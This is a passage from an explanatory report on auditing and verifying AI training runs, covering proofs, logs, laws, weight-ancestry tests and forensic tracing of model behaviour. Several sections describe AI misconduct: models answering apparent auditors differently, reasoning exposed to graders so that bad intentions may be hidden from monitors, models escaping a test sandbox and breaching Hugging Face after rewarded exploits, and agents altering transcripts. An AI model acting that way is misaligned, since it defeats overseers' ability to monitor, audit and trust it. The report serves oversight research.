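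Proving less of the computation takes less time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses LoRA, which freezes the model and trains only small added matrices. It reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step at 2,048 tokens, and a final proof that takes under 0.2 seconds to check. The example model's fine-tuning steps contain about 1,000 times as many tokens. The reported timings also need independent confirmation. Liang and colleagues' comparison, published a year later, doesn't include them, and parts of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* discuss unrelated topics such as sensing people's movements through Wi-Fi.

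In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the developer proves how well the finished model predicts a test text, without proving any of the training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the weights can't be tuned to the test. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text. They added this up from benchmarks of separate operations on artificial numbers, so it isn't the measured time for a complete proof. The proof doesn't establish anything about the model's history, and they warn against reading it as a guarantee of provenance.

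### What elastic reinforcement learning would need

All the replay tests above used supervised training on data that existed before the run. In reinforcement learning, an auditor has to check whether the model generated the training text, whether the grader gave the recorded reward, and whether the trainer computed the update correctly.

The update is the easiest, because the auditor can replay it from the saved trajectories, rewards and generator probabilities. Liang and colleagues note that methods such as GRPO change only the loss function and leave the model's own computation as it was. Each method would still need something extra for an elastic run:

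- Proof-of-learning and OVIG need a commitment to every batch as soon as it exists, because nobody can publish the dataset in advance. OVIG's calibration would also have to cover each number of workers the run might use.
- A rounding log has to cover every training step, and its size grows with the hundreds of billions of tokens that the trainer processes.
- Fixed-order arithmetic needs the arrangement of workers at each step, as in the minimal record described earlier. Only the trainer has to use it, since the generators' text is already on file. For Beam that would have slowed 1,920 GPUs and left 8,576 at full speed.
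- Hawkeye needs the chip type of every machine that took part in a step, including replacements.
- A zero-knowledge proof needs no record of the machines, but the developer would have to prove thousands of steps over far more text than anyone has managed so far.

To check generation, an auditor can run the claimed policy version over the recorded text and compare its probabilities with the logged ones. This is faster than generating the text again because the model can process all the tokens at once. It takes roughly a third of the computation of the training update. Text from another source would tend to contain tokens to which the policy assigns very low probability. The comparison needs a tolerance unless the generator and the checking software produce bit-for-bit identical results, as they do in UniMatch.

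If a trajectory mixes several policy versions, the auditor needs the weights that generated each part. If the developer saved only every hundredth version, the auditor must first recompute the ones in between.

A developer could generate a hundred attempts at a task and log only the few that show a trait it wants. Each would pass the probability check, because the model did write it. To prevent this, the random numbers can be fixed beforehand by computing each one from a published seed and the token's position. The model can then produce only one answer to each prompt, up to rounding, and the auditor can confirm that the log contains that answer. The log must also include rejected attempts, or the developer could still drop the ones it disliked.

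A zero-knowledge proof could replace this check when the weights are secret. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's computation layer by layer, and checking the proof for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. The developer would need a proof for every trajectory it wanted to show was genuine, and the example run has 81.9 million trajectories.

To check grading, the auditor reruns the recorded grader on its exact original inputs, provided that the grader still exists and gives repeatable answers. Replies from outside tools can't be checked this way. Allen and colleagues describe systems called oracles, which can certify that a program fetched certain data from a certain site, but not that the site was right. A developer would have to use an oracle during the run, because a later replay can't recover an uncertified reply.

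## What an outside auditor can establish

Replaying a training run requires the developer's saved states and trajectories, along with a lot of computing power. An outside auditor may have only a finished checkpoint, some documents and a few weeks. Even a thorough audit of that checkpoint is of limited use if the public uses a different model.

### The tested model and the deployed one

Suppose an auditor tests the example developer's specialist for a month and finds it safe. The developer could then train it for another 500 steps or average it with the base model. It could round the weights to fewer bits, as Reflection did for the smallest version of Beam, or put several models behind one name and send easy questions to a cheaper one. Developers do all of this for ordinary reasons, but each change means the public gets a model with weights the auditor never tested.

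If people can download the model, an auditor can compare file hashes to check that it is the one that was tested. Users of an online service don't get the file. If the developer makes the service's answers repeatable, as Tang proposes, an auditor who still has the tested weights can send prompts from ordinary accounts and compare the service's answers with those from the tested weights. If the service passed a random 5% of requests to another model, 59 prompts would give a 95% chance that at least one went there. Real routing is more likely to depend on a request's topic or length, so the prompts would have to cover whatever triggers it. Without repeatable answers, the auditor has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs, and a small change to the model could be hard to distinguish from random variation.

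The right weights can still behave differently for an auditor than for other users. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour outside recognisable tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that auditors can't anticipate new problems from random samples of ordinary use.

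### Claims an auditor might certify

The table lists claims roughly from the easiest to establish to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These are the weights we tested | A hash that the auditor computed | The public may be using other weights |
| The public service runs these weights | Attestation from the serving machines, or repeated comparison of answers | Some requests may go elsewhere |
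| The developer followed its published procedures | Documents and interviews with staff | The procedures may not cover the training history |
| The model descends from the declared parent | The weights of both models | Another model may have written the training text |
| The declared data went into the declared steps | A log with early commitments, and replay of a sample | A few false steps may have escaped the sample |
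| No undisclosed data shaped the model | Exact replay of every step, for this model and its parents | The listed data may have a false origin |

To certify that no undisclosed data shaped a model, an auditor has to check every training step, because such data could have entered at any step left out of a sample. If the auditor replays every step from the starting weights and each one matches exactly, the listed data are sufficient to produce the released weights. The certificate would also have to cover the training of the old assistant that wrote the fine-tuning answers, or state that it doesn't.

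A narrower certificate is more realistic. It might state that the auditor compared the whole log with the declared dataset, found no undeclared files, and replayed 5 of 100 intervals without a mismatch. Readers could then calculate how likely the replay was to miss a false batch.

### What the law requires developers to document

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document them. Under Annex XI, the technical documentation must describe the training process and its main design choices, the type and origin of the data and how the provider filtered it, and the training time and compute. The provider must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form, and companies that sign the code agree to keep each version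 of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The Act also requires a public summary of the training content. The Commission's template has entries for the main datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text, and the models that generated synthetic data. The template covers both pretraining and post-training.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It may not have enough people to do this well. Lawfare's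 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the organisation Pour Demain, which found that planned staffing looks inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve categories, including whether they used synthetic data. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute. DLA Piper (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act as very similar to SB 53 in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires audits. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report serious incidents.

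| Law | In force | What a developer must keep | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation, for ten years under the Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | No period stated | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | $1 million per violation |
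| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same, plus audit reports for as long as a model is deployed and five years more | The same as New York |

None of these laws requires a developer to keep a log of training steps, restarts or reinforcement learning trajectories. The documentation the EU requires comes closest, because it covers the training process and the origin of the data, but it describes the run as a whole. AB 2013's question about synthetic data arguably covers rollouts, but a developer can answer it with a yes. A developer could complete all the required documentation without discovering that its data loader had skipped examples after a restart.

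The state laws also largely let the developer decide when an updated model counts as a different one. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial. Ten small updates could each fall below that threshold and together change the model a great deal.

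Regulators could still ask for more detailed records, though developers can't supply information they never logged. The AI Office has broad power to demand documents, and the RAISE Act lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements.

There is little enforcement to learn from so far. At the start of December 2026, the EU's enforcement powers had been in effect for four months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes a court challenge to AB 2013 by the AI company xAI, which argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. The case is about whether the state can demand a summary at all, so it won't show how a regulator would check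 one.

### State audit laws

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor annually. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text in May, gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" and requires a report on methods, internal controls and any material departures from the law.

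The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which mainly means publishing and following its risk framework. The auditor doesn't certify how a model was produced, but could look more closely at training because the framework has to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. If the developer says that it hashes checkpoints and verifies them before every restart, the auditor can ask to see the hashes, but has much less reason to ask if the developer makes no such commitment.

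California has so far regulated the auditors instead of requiring audits. A law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) tells a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, but doesn't require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit that followed the resulting standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a companion law sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and from then on bars unregistered people from selling or conducting audits of compliance with state law. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), the Transparency Coalition says it expects the state's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that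 advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, argues that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. The coming rules for auditors are an opportunity to specify training records, because the agency must consult AI companies, auditors and academic researchers before finalizing the rules.

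### Ancestry tests on the weights

An auditor without records can still learn something from the model itself. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from separate random initializations. The test relies on hidden units, the intermediate values that each layer computes. These units are numbered arbitrarily, so unit 5 of one model is no more likely to resemble unit 5 of an unrelated model than to resemble any of that model's other units. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their order, so a fine-tuned model's unit 5 still resembles its parent's.

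For each layer, the test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs to make the total similarity as high as possible. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the original numbering:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the two positions in pair i. With five units, if the pairing swaps only the last two, Σ dᵢ² is 2 and r is 0.9. Unrelated models give values near zero. The test converts r to a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

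Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which the child had trained on 750 billion further tokens, over a third as many as its parent was originally trained on. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. By that measure, one descendant of Llama 2 was further from it than two independently trained models were.

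Anyone who wants to hide a model's parent can defeat this version of the test by renumbering the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Many language models compute each hidden unit from two sets of weights, which must follow the same numbering. A more robust version of the test pairs the two models' units once using each set and checks whether the two pairings agree. This works even between models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the developer had reused in a smaller one. It still detected the relationship when Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues retrained single layers from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs looked like ordinary p-values.

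The robust test could confirm that the example's release came from the declared base model. It could not detect the old assistant that wrote the fine-tuning answers, because Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. A positive result also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. A developer's models often share a base, so the version the auditor tested and the one the public uses would both pass.

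### Tests that use the order of the data

An auditor who can't obtain the weights may be able to test the model's answers instead. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, start from the observation that language models remember recent training examples better than early ones. A model should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to text from late in its own training run. The test has four steps:

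1. Draw random sequences from the run's training data and note the position of each.
2. Obtain the probability that the suspect model gives to each sequence.
3. Divide it by the probability from an unrelated reference model, since some text is easy for any model to predict.
4. Calculate the rank correlation ρ between these ratios and the positions.

If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can't reflect the order, whatever the data contain. The strength of the evidence from n sequences depends on

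t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many sequences. To reach a p-value of one in 100 million, it needs about 3,150 sequences if the correlation is 0.1. If the correlation is 0.01, it needs about 315,000 sequences, or about 20 million tokens at 64 tokens per sequence.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. Someone could therefore escape the test by damaging the model, but the damaged model would be of little use to them. The test also works when a service returns only text, because the auditor can estimate the probabilities from the answers. If the auditor has only text posted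 online, a version of the test that takes little compute needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another version needs only a few hundred but requires training extra copies of the model on reshuffled data.

The method has already revealed an apparent error in the documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study how models change during training. The documentation states that the developers removed duplicates from the training data, but the model's probabilities follow the order of the dataset that still contained them (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Few outside checks of a training record have given such clear results. This one was possible because the developers had published the order of both datasets.

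### What a disturbed order does to the test

Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't study interrupted runs, but the effect of an interruption can be estimated mathematically. It should make little difference if the log records the order the run actually followed, because the auditor can use that order. If the log gives only the planned order, some of the positions will be wrong. When a share s of them is wrong at random, the correlation shrinks to about (1 − s) times its former size, and the auditor needs about 1/(1 − s)² times as many sequences. That is 1.44 times as many if a sixth of the positions are wrong, and four times as many if half are. Random errors of this kind make the test less sensitive, but they don't make unrelated models look related.

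Some loader failures would be easier to detect. If the example's fine-tuning job lost its data position at step 500, it would train twice on the early sequences and never on the last ones. The model would tend to give the unseen sequences lower probabilities than the repeated ones, even though the unseen sequences are the most recent in the planned order. The correlation would probably be negative, and an auditor could find the fault without any record of the restart.

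Reinforcement learning causes a more serious problem, because its data aren't in random order. In asynchronous training, long attempts tend to arrive late, and later attempts come from a better-trained policy. An unrelated model might assign higher probability to the later text just because that text is better written. Dividing by a reference model's probabilities reduces this effect, but the p-value is no longer guaranteed to be valid. The test is therefore more reliable on the shuffled data of pretraining and fine-tuning.

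The auditor also needs a reason to trust the training order that the developer supplies. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test for a developer who suspects someone else of using its model, but here the developer is the one being audited. A dishonest developer could sort its declared data by the finished model's probabilities, add some noise and present the result as the training order. The correlation would then look convincing even if the model had never trained on the data. Publishing a hash of the order before training starts would prevent this.

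### The dispute over access

Most developers don't publish the order of their training data, or even a list of what it contains. Auditors and researchers complain that the summaries developers do publish leave out the decisions that matter. Orr gives the example of OpenAI's disclosure under AB 2013, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included. Orr wants to know why developers chose their data as well as what they chose. A web crawler's selection rules, for instance, can favour older English-language sites from established institutions. Documentation written afterwards also tends to present improvised decisions as an orderly process. This is a good reason to record why a batch was skipped or a grader changed at the time, when the engineers still know.

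Developers have reasons to limit what they share. xAI's lawsuit rests partly on trade secrets, and Orr acknowledges that copyright lawsuits have given companies an incentive to say little about their data. Security is a stronger reason for restricting access to weights, since every additional copy or person with access makes theft easier. The Illinois amendment accommodates these concerns by letting a developer require the auditor to work on its premises, restrict notes and copying, and keep the material confidential.

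In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed instead that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, doubts that redactions would be purely technical decisions, and expects auditors who work alongside staff to start adopting the company's point of view.

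If the developer published the root hashes of its training log during the run, it could still withhold entries from an auditor but couldn't remove them unnoticed. The auditor could then report how many entries the developer withheld and from which part of the run. Someone both sides trust would still have to read a sample of the withheld entries to judge whether they were important.

Storing a run's trajectories is cheap, so cost is a weak reason for not keeping records. It is a much better reason for refusing to replay a whole run exactly, given how much reproducible arithmetic slowed Open-1B's training. Skilled auditors are also scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and that even a million documents are useless if the auditors can't talk to the staff. This applies less to a training log, because software can compare a million hashes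 in seconds. But software can only check what the log contains, so an auditor may have to ask an engineer whether someone restarted a job by hand or trained on a machine that isn't listed.

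## Tracing a behaviour back to its cause in training

An investigator starts with something a model did, such as the example model's harmful answer, and works back to the part of training that made it likely, whereas an auditor starts with a developer's claim and looks for evidence that it is true. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on what it calls model forensics, points out that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model has bad aims. When researchers have investigated worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

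### Three tasks that need different evidence

An investigator has to find out what happened in training, show that it caused the behaviour, and find every other model with the same problem.

| Task | Stored records | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Find what happened in training | Essential: trajectories, rewards, and what each grader saw | Little use, because reinforcement learning would generate different text |
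| Show that it caused the behaviour | Can make a cause likely or unlikely | Usually needed for firm proof, with the suspected cause removed |
| Find other affected models | Essential: which models reused the weights, outputs or graders | Not needed, but each model found this way needs testing |

A search of stored records can find events that a sample would miss. After other models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, involving six runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later and much wider search. Such searches can identify which runs to examine, but not which part of training, if any, made the models act as they did.

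### A habit traced through stored outputs

In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its models for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1's release, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but a larger one with GPT-5.4 prompted a second inquiry.

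The staff broke the counts down by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to use language playfully, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

The instructions alone might have explained the difference. To see whether training had contributed, the staff compared outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with others from the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the comparison was within tasks, this result can't be explained by goblins turning up more often in easy tasks.

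That still didn't explain why the model also mentioned goblins to people who had never selected Nerdy. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model used creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Since the reward applied only when the instructions were present, OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread to responses generated without them.

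Reusing model outputs for training could spread the tic further. The reward made goblins more common in rollouts, and some of those rollouts became fine-tuning data, which made the next model more likely to mention goblins too. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples. It also found similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

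OpenAI's account gives strong evidence of what happened in training, and it needed only usage counts, saved outputs and saved rewards. Its evidence about the cause is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the suspect reward. The reward might have favoured playful answers in general, with goblins as a side effect. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in a few thousand saved answers and grading them again could test this. The test takes far less computation than retraining, but it requires the original grader.

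The evidence was good enough to act on for a harmless habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

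### Graders that could see the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. They generally try to keep it away from the graders used in training, because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to stop writing down its bad intentions without giving them up.

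OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally given some graders its models' reasoning during RL. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, assesses the disclosure in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood saw an early draft of the disclosure, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication. OpenAI had scanned past training runs with a system it built to detect this kind of mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories.

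Anthropic had already reported a larger error of the same kind. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes and affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had previously found a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The older Opus 4 also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid exposing it.

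The same essay praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI's own scan later showed otherwise, which suggests that even well-informed outsiders couldn't tell from the models' behaviour.

Redwood Research thinks reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error. If 8% of the examples are faulty, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one is 99.98%. For an error that affects 0.01% of examples, the chance is only 1%, and reaching 95% requires about 30,000 examples. Software can check that many by changing only the reasoning in each trajectory and seeing whether the reward changes. If a log recorded what each grader saw, as the example developer's does, a program could find the exposure without this test by searching every entry.

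### How a small effect can hide

Finding the error showed what had happened, but not whether it had changed the models. OpenAI argued that it probably hadn't changed them substantially. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' rewards. A monitorability score, which measures how useful the reasoning is to someone monitoring the model, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant for comparison and found no effect on the score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

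Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added about deploying the models. The evidence ruled out a large effect that changed most of the graders' decisions or made the reasoning generally less informative, but not a small effect on the few trajectories that matter most.

The review illustrates this with a hypothetical case. Suppose the faulty grader scores 1.5% of all trajectories, the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowers the reward only when it does. This would affect 15 in every million trajectories. (The review's own figure is ten times too high.) In a run the size of the example model's, that would still be about 1,200 trajectories, all training the model not to mention the goal. The rest of the model's reasoning would stay the same, and the monitorability score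 might too.

OpenAI's comparison of graders could easily miss the penalty in the hypothetical case, which affects only 0.1% of decisions. The comparison found that giving graders access to the reasoning changed their decisions about as often as slightly rewording the instructions of graders without access. If rewording changes 3% of decisions, an extra 1% due to the reasoning could go unnoticed. A more sensitive test would search the saved trajectories for reasoning that mentions dangerous goals and regrade only those trajectories, with and without showing the grader the reasoning. Averaging over everything the faulty grader scored would shrink the penalty to a thousandth of its size in those cases.

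Whether a small effect matters also depends on the amount of training. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning changed 1% of the decisions on 1.5% of those tokens, 1.5 billion tokens would be affected, which may be more than in almost any published experiment on how training makes reasoning less informative. OpenAI knows the real total but treats it as commercially sensitive.

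OpenAI reported experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accident did in any released model. OpenAI measured little change in properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, but thinks a model might learn to hide a rare bad intention at a different speed. Its reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed mentions of dangerous goals or similar signs. OpenAI staff said they considered the hypothetical case unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

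### How many reruns a comparison needs

A real error in training may not be what caused a behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, largely because of training, but doubts that the accidental grading of their reasoning is the main reason. The models sometimes think in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to see, and habits learned there may carry over to the reasoning.

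The direct way to test a suspected cause is to train the model several times with it and several times without it. Repeated runs differ by chance even with the same settings, because of rounding, timing and random sampling. Suppose σ is the standard deviation of the measured behaviour between such runs, Δ is the true effect of the suspected cause, and each group has n runs. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of

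σ √(2/n)

By the usual convention, an investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. This requires the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

n ≈ 15.7 (σ/Δ)²

Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. In the earlier example of removing a dataset, where σ was twice Δ, 32 runs per group would give about an even chance of detecting the effect, and 63 per group would give an 80% chance.

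Now suppose the example model gives harmful answers to 3% of test prompts, and the log shows that a faulty grader sometimes rewarded such answers. Identical reinforcement learning runs vary by 0.5 points, and testing each model on 10,000 prompts adds a sampling error of 0.17 points. These combine to

σ = √(0.5² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.53 points

| True effect of the faulty grader | Runs in each group | Total runs |
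|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | 4 |
| 1 point | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 points | 18 | 36 |
| 0.1 points | about 440 | about 880 |

The table assumes that the investigator already knows σ. Estimating it from the same few runs requires slightly more runs. More test prompts hardly help, because most of the variation is between runs. Even a million prompts per model would only reduce the last row to about 390 runs per group.

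Reinforcement learning for Beam took about 28 days on roughly 10,500 GPUs. At that rate, ten runs one after another would take about 280 days and would reliably detect the faulty grader only if it caused at least a third of the harmful answers.

A developer is more likely to do one rerun and compare it with the original. With σ at 0.53 points, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.1 points, so the grader would have to account for 70% of the harmful answers. If the comparison finds no difference, the developer should report the smallest effect it could have detected. The same applies to a rerun like that of GPT-5.4 Instant. An unchanged score is good evidence against an effect several times the normal variation between runs, but weak evidence against smaller ones.

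The original run may also be unrepresentative of its group. If the investigation began because the model gave unusually many harmful answers, chance probably explains part of the excess, and a rerun would tend to score better even with the same faulty grader. The investigator should therefore train new models for both groups. OpenAI's comparison had less of this problem because a scan of training records, rather than a bad score, prompted it.

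Investigators can sometimes reduce the computation needed. If a fault entered late in training, as the smaller error in Opus 4.6 did, both groups of runs can start from the last full checkpoint before it. The runs are then shorter and will probably vary less, since they share most of their history. An investigator can also enlarge the fault and scale the result down, assuming that the effect is proportional to the fault's size. Redwood Research makes the same assumption in its estimates. It says that it knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, but that teams training the largest models probably know much more.

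Deterministic software lets an investigator repeat the original run exactly, except for one group of trajectories, but the investigator still needs a control group. Removing even a harmless group would slightly change a training step, after which the model would generate different text and end up different. The investigator therefore has to remove several harmless groups of the same size, in separate runs, and check that removing the suspect group makes a bigger difference.

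This makes stored outputs more valuable. A training run counts as a single observation, but it contains millions of trajectories that an investigator can compare. In the goblin inquiry, investigators could compare thousands of answers without training anything. Such comparisons show what the reward favoured, and a few reruns can then test whether the model learned it.

### Finding the other affected models

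A developer that has found a cause needs to know which other models it affected. When the cause is a dataset, a grader or a parent model, the lineage graph provides a list of candidates. A fault in the training software can affect models that share a set-up, so the developer also has to search by code version and task type. Anthropic's larger grading error, for example, affected three models because they trained with the same faulty set-up.

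A model on the list doesn't necessarily have the problem, and some behaviours are much easier to test for than others. Anyone can count how often a model mentions goblins. Hidden reasoning is harder to detect, because a model that has learned to leave a thought out of its reasoning looks the same as one that never had the thought. Redwood Research worries about this in models that OpenAI fine-tunes on the outputs of earlier ones. The new models might inherit uninformative reasoning, and the developer might later find it very hard to discover what had happened to the earlier models. According to the review, it is very plausible that this matters more than the accidental grading did.

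The search also has to be quick. About four months passed between OpenAI's first goblin count and the retirement of the Nerdy personality, long enough for the next model's training to start. A developer that suspects a dataset could label it at once and keep it out of new runs until the investigation ends, since excluding suspect examples requires much weaker evidence than proving they caused harm. The developer cannot control outputs that have already left the company. If another developer has trained on them, only that developer's records will show it.

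### The training history behind the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking abilities and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and Redwood Research estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

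OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the research model had trained during a period when agents had unintended ways to contact one another and reach the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the report also describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when the proper tools didn't work, and in some cases received positive rewards afterwards. OpenAI says such rewards can reinforce the behaviour.

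This makes training a plausible cause, but doesn't establish how much of the incident training explains. The research model was also highly persistent, and a persistent model might have looked for a way out even if training had never rewarded it for doing so. Comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol can't settle the question, because the two models differ in other ways. The logs could show how often training rewarded such behaviour, and retraining without those episodes could show how much they mattered.

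The independent inquiry didn't cover the earlier training events or OpenAI's own investigation, so the public account of the models' training comes from OpenAI alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July.

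The records were also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in places and on a small scale. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The altered transcripts came from tests, not training, but a model could tamper with a training log in the same way if it had access to it. Having a separate service write the log is meant to prevent this.

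Although the scope was narrow, OpenAI was open with the investigators. It invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, gave them a fuller set of transcripts, and made no important redactions beyond those the report describes. Even so, METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

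### What outside investigators want and what developers offer

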